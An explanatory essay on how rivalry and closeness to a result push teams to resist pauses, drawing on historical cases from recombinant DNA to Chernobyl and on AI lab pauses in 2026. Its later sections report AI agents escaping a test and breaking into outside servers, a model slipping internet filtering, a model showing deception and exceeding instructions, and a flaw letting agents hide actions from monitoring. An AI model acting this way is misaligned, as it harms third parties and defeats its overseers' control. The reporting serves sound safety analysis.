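Rivalry and being close to a result can both make a team resist a pause, but their effects change differently as the result approaches. Suppose only the first team to get a result benefits from it, and a rival has a 5% chance of getting it each month. A team with 12 months left has a 54.0% chance of being first (0.95¹²). Pausing for a month lowers that to 51.3% (0.95¹³), a loss of 2.7 percentage points. With one month left, the same pause lowers the team's chance by 4.8 points.

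Without a rival, the pause does not put the prize at risk, but an impatient team still dislikes the delay. Under the steep discounting formula used earlier, V/(1 + D), a result worth 100 that is 12 months away feels worth 7.7 today, and a month's delay reduces that to 7.1. When the result is one month away, the same delay reduces how much it feels worth from 50 to 33.3.

| Months left | Average loss to a rival from a one-month pause | Loss felt from the same pause with no rival |
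|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 16.7 |

The loss a pause causes because of the rival is already large a year before the result and less than doubles by the last month, while the loss from impatience grows about thirtyfold. The numbers are invented and the formula exaggerates impatience, but the difference suggests a way to tell the two pressures apart. A team that would have objected just as strongly a year ago is probably worried about rivals. If it accepted the pause condition then and objects only now, being close to the result is the more likely cause, unless a rival has recently caught up.

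If companies agreed to pause together, they would remove the first kind of loss but not the second. Even if every competitor had stopped, the head of training might still ask for her two days. A rival also doesn't always justify refusing a short pause. In the example, a team that paused for a week with the result almost ready would lose about 1.2 of the 100, and less if coming second were worth something.

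### Who can safely say stop?

The people who notice a danger are often junior, and objecting can hurt them more than listening would hurt the company. What happens to people who speak up therefore affects whether others do.

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that its work required a high degree of trust.

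The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

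The public accounts don't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't said exactly what the three shared, and it needs staff to protect confidential information, especially when outsiders are investigating a security failure. But if staff can't tell which conversations with an investigator are allowed, the safest choice for each of them is to say less.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the three had tried to halt a project, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of being close to a breakthrough. The firings may still affect the next person who wants to halt one. In the letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they wrote that communications about the firings had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". This claim comes from three people with a grievance rather than from a survey of the staff. If they are right, though, that fear would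 discourage warnings even if OpenAI had good grounds for every dismissal.

Outsiders have less to lose than team members. Esade's *What game theory can tell us about group decision-making* describes a study of committee votes in which the members could become unable to stop escalation once it began. Outside advisers were more willing to give negative feedback in time. But they can lose this advantage if they get close to the team. *Vicarious Entrapment* argues that handing a failing project to a new decision-maker may not help if the newcomer feels connected to the person who started it. An evaluator who has worked beside the training team for a year may want the run to succeed almost as much as they do.

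### When AI agents do part of the work

AI companies now assign some of their research to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents have no careers to protect, but they might still continue work they should abandon. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* tested this in 6,500 trials by giving o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, versions of Staw's investment task.

| Role of the model | What it did about a failing division |
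|---|---|
| Investor who had chosen the division | Gave it $4.65 million of $20 million, on average |
| Investor who had inherited the choice | Gave it $5.18 million of $20 million, on average |
| Adviser to an executive who wanted to reinvest | Supported the plan in 0 of 500 trials |
| Executive discussing the decision with an adviser, also played by a model | Escalated in 46.2% of trials |
| One of two equal partners, both played by models | Escalated in 99.2% of trials |
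| Executive whose career and savings depended on the division | Gave it 69% of $50 million, on average |

When the model decided alone, it gave slightly less to a division it had chosen itself, the opposite of what Staw's participants did. The results changed sharply when two copies exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding, especially as equals. Curseu and colleagues similarly found that groups escalated more over money when they had to decide together.

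The group result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because its reported averages are inconsistent. The paper reports that one division received an average of 46.2% of the money in one kind of group and 99.2% in the other, but only 48.7% overall. With groups of almost equal size, the overall figure should be about 73%. For the result in the last row of the table, the prompt gave the executive falling job security, a divorce and a child's tuition fees all at once. There was no comparison group without these pressures, so nobody can tell which of them mattered.

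The more recent *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, all released before 2026. It combined sunk cost with three other biases of judgement, so its results don't isolate the effect of sunk cost and provide less evidence about escalation. Prompts that warned the models about these biases made their answers 4.4% less accurate. Telling an agent to ignore what it has already spent may therefore not be enough.

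None of these tests varied how close the model was to finishing, and the agents companies use now are far more capable than the models tested. But a company could fairly easily test the effect of closeness directly, which the research on people has not done, by giving hundreds of copies of one agent the same stop order at different distances from the goal.

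## What have scientists done when a stop condition met a result within reach?

Nobody can run experiments that order scientists to stop on the verge of a discovery, so the nearest substitute is history. In three well-known cases, researchers or engineers continued although a stop condition seemed to apply, and in three others they stopped.

These cases can't show how often people stop, because they are famous for how they turned out. Suppose 1,000 teams close to a result meet a pause condition, and 900 of them stop. Historians might remember five of the 100 that carried on, because somebody died or a reporter found out, and five of the 900 that stopped, because they did it in public. Counting only the remembered cases would suggest that half the teams carried on, when only 10% did. The cases are more useful for seeing how some teams came to carry on and what was different about those that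 stopped.

### The insulin gene, 1977

In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a German biochemist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), was trying to copy the rat gene for insulin into bacteria. Hardly anyone had cloned a mammal's gene before, and the method might one day let bacteria make human insulin for people with diabetes. He needed a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, to carry the gene. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the work, had issued safety guidelines the previous summer that allowed scientists to use a plasmid only after the NIH director had certified it.

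The UCSF scientists wanted to use a new plasmid, pBR322, which they expected to work best. In mid-January an NIH committee approved it provisionally but asked for more data before the director certified it. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for a US bioethics commission, describes how the news travelled by phone from a conference in Miami to one UCSF laboratory and from there to Ullrich, who started work. In his 2006 oral history, *Molecular Biologist at UCSF and Genentech*, Ullrich recalls not knowing that approval and certification were different. He also recalls that another biologist had urged him around Christmas to ignore the bureaucracy and use the plasmid, but that he waited because he was afraid of getting into trouble.

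Nobody seriously disputes that he broke the rule by accident. The argument is about what happened after the group learned of the mistake.

| Date in 1977 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 4 | Ullrich and colleagues learn that the director has not certified pBR322 |
| March 2 | Ullrich confirms that the bacteria contain the insulin gene |
| March 9 to 15 | Howard Goodman, head of Ullrich's laboratory, talks to two companies about the result |
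| March 19 | Ullrich destroys the bacteria, according to the laboratory heads |
| April 18 | The NIH certifies a different plasmid, pMB9 |
| May 9 | The group submits a paper that describes the work as done with pMB9 |
| July 7 | The NIH certifies pBR322 |

After February 4 the group made no new clones but kept growing and examining the ones it had. UCSF's own biosafety committee later found no satisfactory explanation for the continued work. To comply, the group would have had to wait about ten weeks, until April 18, and start again with a plasmid it liked less.

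That would have been a short delay if nobody else had been after the gene, but a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert was also pursuing it. Ullrich says the news from Harvard led two competing UCSF laboratories to work together. The UCSF scientists learned only later that Gilbert's team was having serious trouble too. Like the structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed, they seem to have overestimated the risk of being beaten.

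The researchers also had a result they could sell. Goodman phoned the drug company Eli Lilly a week after Ullrich confirmed the result, and then phoned Genentech, a new biotechnology firm. His notes of a call to Genentech read: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

The NIH could check on the group only if somebody told it about the work. William Rutter, the other laboratory head, phoned the NIH's deputy director in March. Rutter later testified that he meant to convey the facts without creating a need for formal disclosure, and that the two of them decided the clones should be destroyed. But a few days later Rutter and Goodman narrowed the rule to exclude what they most wanted to keep, the purified DNA. They exchanged registered letters recording a decision to keep it, on the grounds that any danger lay in living bacteria.

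UCSF's biosafety committee heard of the affair in May, through a rumour that began with a technician. The NIH office in charge of the guidelines heard in September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, phoned about it. His article led to a Senate hearing that November. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error, but by the dates they later gave, they took just over six weeks to do so. The Crimson article also reported that other scientists were surprised at how fast the group had redone the experiment, since the paper went out three weeks after the NIH certified pMB9.

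Ullrich responds that he had used only half of his copied genetic material the first time, so he could repeat the experiment quickly, and that Goodman had already drafted the paper and just changed the name of the plasmid. In 1995, in a patent dispute between the university and Lilly, a federal judge found instead that the group had knowingly broken the guidelines after February 4 and had published data from the forbidden plasmid. Some caution is warranted because Lilly's expert witness was Gilbert, the old rival. But Ullrich agreed in court that one of the matches between the old data and the published data was very unlikely to be chance.

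An appeals court overturned part of the decision in 1997 because the choice of plasmid would not have mattered to a patent examiner. But the court also remarked in its ruling, which Justia reproduces, that pBR322 "appears to have been used". Ullrich maintains that he destroyed everything he had, though he can't vouch for what others in the laboratory kept.

The violation harmed nobody. Tests completed that May showed that pBR322, in weakened bacteria, was among the safest options available. The plasmid's designers had expected this, but nobody had the data in February.

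### The last dose group, 1999

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Babies with the complete form usually die. People with a partial form can manage it with a low-protein diet and drugs, although this treatment is hard to keep to and only partly effective (Steinbrook, 2008). James Wilson's team at the University of Pennsylvania had engineered a weakened cold virus to carry a working copy of the OTC gene into the liver.

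The trial tested safety by giving each successive group of patients a larger dose. Scientific American reports that Gelsinger was the 18th patient and was in the final group, which received the highest dose. He died on September 17, 1999, four days after the infusion.

The team's trial plan, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had accepted, required the researchers to halt and consult the agency if patients reacted badly enough. Several patients on lower doses had already had severe liver reactions. At a public meeting that December, the researchers admitted that they should have told the FDA sooner about two people who became very sick. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn researchers admit lapses in gene study* (1999), they also said that nobody could have predicted Gelsinger's reaction, and Wilson insisted that the team had never expected anything like it.

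The FDA took a harsher view, and its letter to Wilson listed a failure to abide by the stopping criteria. It also refused to consider changes the team had made to the trial plan in July and November 1998, because Wilson had never submitted them. The team had therefore been working from a version of the rules that the FDA had not approved. Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* adds that Gelsinger's ammonia level was too high for him to enter the trial.

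The team needed just a few more patients to finish the trial, but finishing it would only have shown which doses people could tolerate. Developing a cure would still have required years of further work. Stopping to consult the FDA might have delayed the team by weeks or months. The delay would have made very little difference to Gelsinger, who was already living with the disease on his existing treatment. Babies with the complete form might have waited longer for a therapy, which was a serious reason to hurry but did not justify leaving the regulator uninformed.

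Wilson said the team went on because of the kind of toxicity the earlier patients had shown. The team had apparently come to see severe liver reactions as manageable, much as engineers had judged the damaged seals on Challenger's boosters. Wilson's critics pointed to his financial stake. He owned stock in Genovo, the company developing the therapy, and stood to gain millions if it worked. He denied that this had influenced him.

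In January 2000 the FDA suspended every gene therapy study at Wilson's institute. One of the most serious allegations, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Govt suspends U. gene therapy research* (2000), was that the researchers had lied to patients about the risks. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Wilson's explanation rejected* reported that the agency had rejected Wilson's written defence. In its *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002), the FDA accused him of having "repeatedly and deliberately violated federal regulations". The case ended in 2005 without a court deciding whether the violations were deliberate. In a civil settlement, the institutions paid about a million dollars and nobody admitted wrongdoing.

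The FDA could enforce the stopping criteria only if it knew about the reactions, and it relied on Wilson's team to report them.

### The Chernobyl turbine test, 1986

The engineers at Chernobyl were trying to fix a safety problem. If the station lost its electricity supply, diesel generators would take about a minute to start powering the pumps that cooled the reactor. The engineers hoped a turbine could power the pumps in the meantime as it slowed down. Three earlier attempts to show this had failed. On April 25, 1986, the plant was about to shut down its fourth reactor for maintenance, and the engineers might not get another chance to test the turbine for a year.

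The test programme at Chernobyl called for the reactor to run at 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat. A regional grid controller asked the plant to keep supplying power that afternoon, which delayed the test by about nine hours, into the night shift. Shortly after midnight, the reactor's power fell by accident to around 30 megawatts. The operators could raise it only to 200, but they went ahead with the test, which needed less than a minute. They began at 1:23 a.m., and about 36 seconds later someone pressed the emergency shutdown button. The reactor exploded within seconds, and about 30 people died in the explosion or over the following months.

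In 1992, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the UN's atomic energy agency, moved much of the blame for the Chernobyl accident to the reactor's design in a revised account known as INSAG-7. Its 1986 account, which relied on what Soviet officials had said, had largely blamed people who wanted a result too much. At low power, the reactor tended to speed itself up. The control rods had graphite ends, so lowering them to stop the reactor could at first raise the power in part of the core. Specialists had seen this happen at another plant in 1983, but nobody had properly warned the operators.

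INSAG-7 also withdrew some of the accusations against the operators. The earlier report had said that the rules forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts for long, but there was no such rule. The test programme did specify 700 megawatts, so the operators departed from their own plan without breaking a general rule.

The one real stop rule that remained required the operators to shut down at once if the equivalent of fewer than 15 control rods was left in the core. Later calculations put the figure at about eight just before the test. The operators probably didn't know this, because they had no convenient gauge and the computer took several minutes to work out the number. The rule books also gave them little reason to think that the number mattered for an emergency shutdown.

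The participants disagreed about who had pressured whom. In some accounts, Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, bullied two younger operators into raising the power again after it fell. Both operators died within weeks. Dyatlov denied bullying them and continued to blame the reactor's design after he left prison.

Being close to a result may still have played a part. When the power collapsed, the obvious alternative was to finish the planned shutdown and try the test again the following year. Instead, the crew spent half an hour raising the reactor to a fraction of the intended power. The engineers treated the exercise as an electrical test, so no independent nuclear safety specialist had reviewed it, and no one in the control room had the job of calling it off. But the case is weaker evidence of disobedience than its reputation suggests, because the crew didn't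 know it had crossed a limit.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75

Three years before the insulin affair, molecular biologists chose to stop some of their most promising work. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, described a plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. The virus could cause tumours in animals and the bacteria live in the human gut, so Robert Pollack, who was teaching a course she attended, phoned her supervisor, Paul Berg, in alarm. Berg dropped the experiment. A scientist who stops alone can lose a discovery to others who continue. According to Yi (2025), Mertz held back because of these safety concerns, while John Morrow, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer did a celebrated cloning experiment in 1973.

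In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking all scientists to pause some work with recombinant DNA, meaning DNA joined from different sources. They wanted to halt experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those using DNA from animal viruses. They asked only for caution with other animal DNA. The US genome institute, NHGRI, describes the request more broadly than this, as a halt to most recombinant DNA experiments. The halt lasted about seven months, until 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on draft rules for resuming.

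Cook-Deegan reports no known violations of this voluntary halt. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so a violation could have gone unnoticed, but the field was small and scientists would have had trouble publishing a forbidden result. Not everyone who complied was enthusiastic. By the time of the Asilomar meeting, James Watson, who had signed the letter, wanted the restrictions lifted.

Cook-Deegan compares the halt to drivers holding their positions for a few laps under a caution flag. Everyone lost the same seven months, so nobody fell behind. There was also no particular result in sight. Some laboratories could have done the forbidden experiments within weeks and others hadn't learned the technique, but all of them had plenty of permitted work.

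### The bird flu pause, 2012–13

By late 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had each produced a version of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed between people. A US advisory board recommended that journals publish the two studies without the details needed to repeat them.

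On January 20, 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such work for 60 days. They said the pause would give them time to explain the benefits of the research and governments time to discuss the risks. They kept extending it because governments hadn't settled their rules, and ended it in January 2013. Even then, they asked scientists working in the United States or with US funding to wait until the US government had settled its rules.

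The 60-day pause grew to six times its planned length, the opposite of what people usually worry about with deadlines. The timing helps explain why. Fouchier and Kawaoka already had their main results and had submitted their papers, both of which appeared in full within six months of the announcement. The pause delayed later experiments, such as those to find out which further mutations mattered, but it didn't take a discovery away from anyone. The researchers argued that this delay could leave the world less prepared for a pandemic, and perhaps it did.

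They may also have stopped partly to keep control, since a field that stops by itself has a better chance of helping to write the rules than one that waits for a government to act. Some critics saw the pause as public relations, and the announcement did defend the research at some length. Even if the motive was partly self-interested, the few laboratories able to do the work complied for a year.

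### One more year for LEP, 2000

Management at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, scheduled the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP) to shut down at the end of September 2000. The laboratory was closing LEP to free its 27-kilometre tunnel for a more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), not because of any danger.

That summer, one of LEP's four experiments recorded a few collisions that looked as if they had produced a Higgs boson. Physicists had been searching for the particle for decades because finding it would confirm their explanation of how other particles get their mass. The LEP physicists asked for more time, and CERN gave them about another month.

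The short extension strengthened the hint somewhat but didn't settle the question. By early November, the physicists put the chance of seeing such an excess without a Higgs boson at roughly four in a thousand. Particle physicists normally claim a discovery only when that chance is below one in a million, because they look in many places and often see flukes. The LEP physicists asked to keep the collider running through 2001.

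The committees advising CERN couldn't agree on whether to keep LEP running. Supporters feared that the Tevatron, a rival collider near Chicago that was about to restart after an upgrade, would make the discovery first. They were also right that once CERN had taken LEP apart, nobody could go back and check. Opponents noted that most of the evidence came from a single experiment. Another year would also have delayed the LHC and cost CERN a lot of money in disrupted contracts. On November 8 the director-general, Luciano Maiani, decided to close LEP. Many of the physicists were bitter, and some said publicly that CERN was throwing away the discovery of a lifetime.

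Later measurements show how close they had been. LEP would have produced the Higgs boson mainly alongside another particle, the Z boson, so each collision needed enough energy for both. In the units physicists use for mass and energy (GeV), the Z weighs about 91, and the hints pointed to a Higgs boson of about 115:

115 + 91 = 206

LEP could reach 209, just enough. But when the LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012, its mass turned out to be about 125:

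125 + 91 = 216

The physicists had felt very close to a discovery, but LEP was about 7 GeV short of the energy needed to produce the particle, so another year at the same energy would almost certainly have found nothing. By 2003, their final analysis of the LEP data had already weakened the hint, raising the chance of a fluke from 0.4% to about 9%.

Maiani didn't know this either. If the mass had been 115, he would have made the same decision on the same evidence, and people would now cite it as a warning against stopping too early.

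### What separates the two groups

| Case | Who set the condition | How close the result was | Cost of stopping | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Went on** | | | | |
| Insulin gene | NIH | Almost in hand | About ten weeks, with a rival at work | NIH, if somebody told it |
| Gene therapy | The team, with FDA approval | Last dose group | Probably weeks or months | FDA, through the team's reports |
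| Chernobyl | Plant rules and the test programme | Minutes away | About a year | Nobody independent |
| **Stopped** | | | | |
| Recombinant DNA | Leading scientists in the field | Varied between laboratories | Seven months, shared by all | Colleagues and journals |
| Bird flu | Researchers in the field | Main results complete | A year, shared by all | Colleagues and funders |
| LEP | CERN's management | Felt very close, but out of reach | The machine, for good | Management, which ran the machine |

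The size of the loss doesn't explain which teams stopped. If it did, LEP should have been the hardest to stop, because its physicists gave up more than anybody else in the table. The insulin group would have lost ten weeks by stopping.

Who had to agree to continue matters more. The physicists at LEP couldn't run the collider without CERN's management, so they could only argue against stopping, which they did openly. At UCSF, Pennsylvania and Chernobyl, the people who wanted the result also decided whether to go on, and the outsiders who might have objected learned what had happened weeks or months later, or after the accident. None of these teams openly refused an order to stop. Goodman and Rutter decided that the rule didn't cover purified DNA, Wilson's team saw the reactions as manageable, and the Chernobyl crew settled for 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700.

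The molecular biologists and the flu researchers policed themselves, without an outside decision-maker. But they stopped together and in public, so nobody lost ground by complying, and anyone who cheated would have broken a promise to people who would later read the paper. It doesn't seem to have mattered whether scientists believed in the rules. Cook-Deegan describes Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist who called the dangers of recombinant DNA imaginary and complained loudly about the guidelines. Investigators who looked into his laboratory in 1977 concluded that he had kept to the safety rules.

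Closeness to a result also fits the pattern. The teams that continued were all in the last stage of a project, while the flu researchers had already finished the work they cared about most, and the molecular biologists varied in how close they were to their results. The people at LEP were the only ones who stopped when they felt very close, and they stopped because somebody else made them. Closeness, secrecy and control over the decision would all explain the same outcomes in these cases, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

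The nearest thing to a fair comparison is between two decisions Ullrich made on the same project under the same guidelines. By his account, he refused to use the uncertified plasmid at Christmas, when waiting would have lost him only time. In February, when he and his colleagues learned that they were breaking the rule, they already had clones that might contain the gene, and they kept working on them. By then the lab heads were also more closely involved, and the violation had already happened, so stopping meant admitting it. But the biggest difference was the clones, which the group had only because of a misunderstanding on the phone.

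## What happened when AI labs paused in 2026?

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and held back a model it had planned to launch, and Anthropic put off a training run. Several companies also reportedly stopped research on code-breaking because a US intelligence agency asked them to. These cases are more relevant to AI teams than that of a biology laboratory in 1977, but the companies wrote much of the record themselves and rarely said how close anyone was to finishing.

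### OpenAI's summer pause

The first pause came after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face. They also hacked four services that OpenAI did not name, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

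In a longer pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a form of later training in which a model improves through feedback. When OpenAI announced the pause on August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold.

OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra played no part, and to the finding that Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. The attack probably caused the two-week pause, which seems to have begun before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on August 7. OpenAI did not say when the pause began, but if it was over by August 18, it must have started by August 4. The Associated Press dates it to July in Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The finding about Astra led to stricter security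 for all work with that model, and many of its training and testing jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to safer systems.

The order matters because a company can hardly carry on as before when its agents have just broken into a stranger's servers. A promise to stop because of a test result, before anything has gone wrong, is harder to keep. Forlini reports that OpenAI had made such a promise in its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy document that committed it to pausing model development once a model reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI said only that Astra "may" have reached that threshold, and continued training on a smaller scale.

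The pause was still expensive. Experts told Fortune that investigating the hack had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it monitored, and this addition continues after a pause ends. OpenAI went ahead despite its rivalry with Anthropic, which had said four days before the announcement that a pause on its own most capable models would not be necessary if it followed its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

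Some of the pressure on OpenAI favored stopping. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone. In the earlier example, the head of training wants to continue while other people want her to stop, but a real company also employs people who will resign if it doesn't stop. Its management may prefer pausing to losing them.

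The summer pause had no clear end. Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*. OpenAI halted training again about a month later.

### The September halt and the restart

On September 20, an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the model gained limited internet access and that OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* also reported that a kill switch failed.

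The public heard about the pause several days later. On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Hours later it said it had paused training. OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to the escape on September 20, but Condon reported the two announcements together, which made the website incidents look like the cause.

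The sources also leave some doubt about how long the halt lasted. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives 11 days, the time from the escape to the restart on October 1. If OpenAI stopped training only on September 25, when it told the public, the halt lasted about six days.

OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. That is a reasonable aim but a loose condition, since the company that wants to restart also decides when it is confident. OpenAI did bar internet access during the training of its frontier models, and it set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had fixed. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use.

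OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed frontier AI training three weeks earlier, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders who relied on public announcements had no chance to object beforehand.

The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, had published findings from a pilot review earlier in the year. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

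An 11-day pause could have come from a team that wanted to get back to work as soon as it had closed the known gap, or from a well-staffed team that did everything necessary. Without an outside check on the restart, the length of the pause can't show which happened.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, with training still halted, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The Associated Press described this as a delay, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that the company would not release the model and cited a Wall Street Journal report that it had scrapped the launch.

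Researchers at OpenAI had raised concerns about the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what people had asked it to do without asking for further directions. Jain said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI held the model back even though the launch was due within about a month and its annual conference for software developers started the next day. But being close to a launch is different from being close to a discovery. The researchers had already built the model and tested what it could do, so they gave up revenue and attention, and perhaps some credit for being first.

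OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to wait, because few businesses would want to give their work to a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. The decision would be harder with a model that customers would love and that worried only the security staff.

### Anthropic's delayed run

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) contrasted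 this with OpenAI's pause in September.

This answers one objection to OpenAI's pauses, that companies stop only after something has gone wrong. But it is hard to check whether the pause delayed pretraining. Under StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that using the announcement as cover for racing ahead would be so egregious that someone inside would expose it. An outsider who doesn't know when the next pretraining run would have started can't tell a real delay from a gap in the schedule, though the embedded evaluators Anthropic has let into the company might be able to.

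*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits of powerful AI are so large. Amodei wants companies to slow down enough to develop it safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

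### Whether six weeks is a long time

Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay.

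The estimate assumes that Anthropic delays one pretraining run and carries on with the rest of its research. Staff can still test ideas on smaller models and use existing ones to speed up their work. When the run finally starts, it can use whatever they have learned in the meantime. A simple sum, which is not the group's own method, shows how little the research would have to suffer. If it ran at 94% of its normal speed for 42 days, the company would lose

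42 × (1 − 0.94) ≈ 2.5 days

If Anthropic had stopped all its research for the same period, it would have lost the full 42 days. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption that research continues.

Amodei is measuring how much of a company's lead over its rivals a delay to its next model would use up. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay could use up nearly half of that lead. The company could lose those six weeks in the market and still reach some later level of ability almost on time. It might not lose the full six weeks, because a training run that starts later can produce a better model.

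Both sides have a stake in how the delay is judged. Anthropic looks more responsible if people think the delay was a large sacrifice. The AI Futures Project wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, so it is bound to be disappointed by six weeks without such a pause. Its forecast also omits Anthropic's stated purpose for the delay. If the company uses the six weeks to make its models much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later than they would have otherwise.

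A company can more easily comply with a pause that barely slows its research. If the group's estimate of a two- or three-day delay is about right, Anthropic's researchers lost very little progress, whatever the company lost commercially. The group expects the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic announced at the same time to cause more delay, provided it stays in place.

### The halt in cryptography research

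The cryptography halt began in the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the US government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The news alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and the administration asked the companies to pause the work. This account comes from an Axios article of December 6, which interstice (2026) reposted in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption.

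Axios wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. A day later, Reuters reported that all of them had, citing two unnamed people, in a story Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Both sources said Google had almost stopped its cryptography research in November, and one said Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. Other news organisations had already reported a pause at OpenAI.

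Reuters' account is probably more accurate because it is later and more specific. But the NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters' questions. OpenAI pointed to a joint statement with Anthropic about limiting customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, and declined to say more. Two people who know one company well could also be relying on hearsay about the others.

According to the sources, AI researchers and cryptographers were frustrated. One source complained that leading American companies were nearly at a standstill just when people were worrying about weaknesses in older encryption. The same source said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers are working on the same problem, the pause could have used up nearly two-thirds of that lead. The other source said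 some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government on a podcast broadcast on December 6. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies conduct it and who sees the results. He also called encryption "a little bit of special case", so he might not accept the same control over other research. He has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the NSA. According to Axios, the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, so a company that refused the agency's request might have trouble with its next launch.

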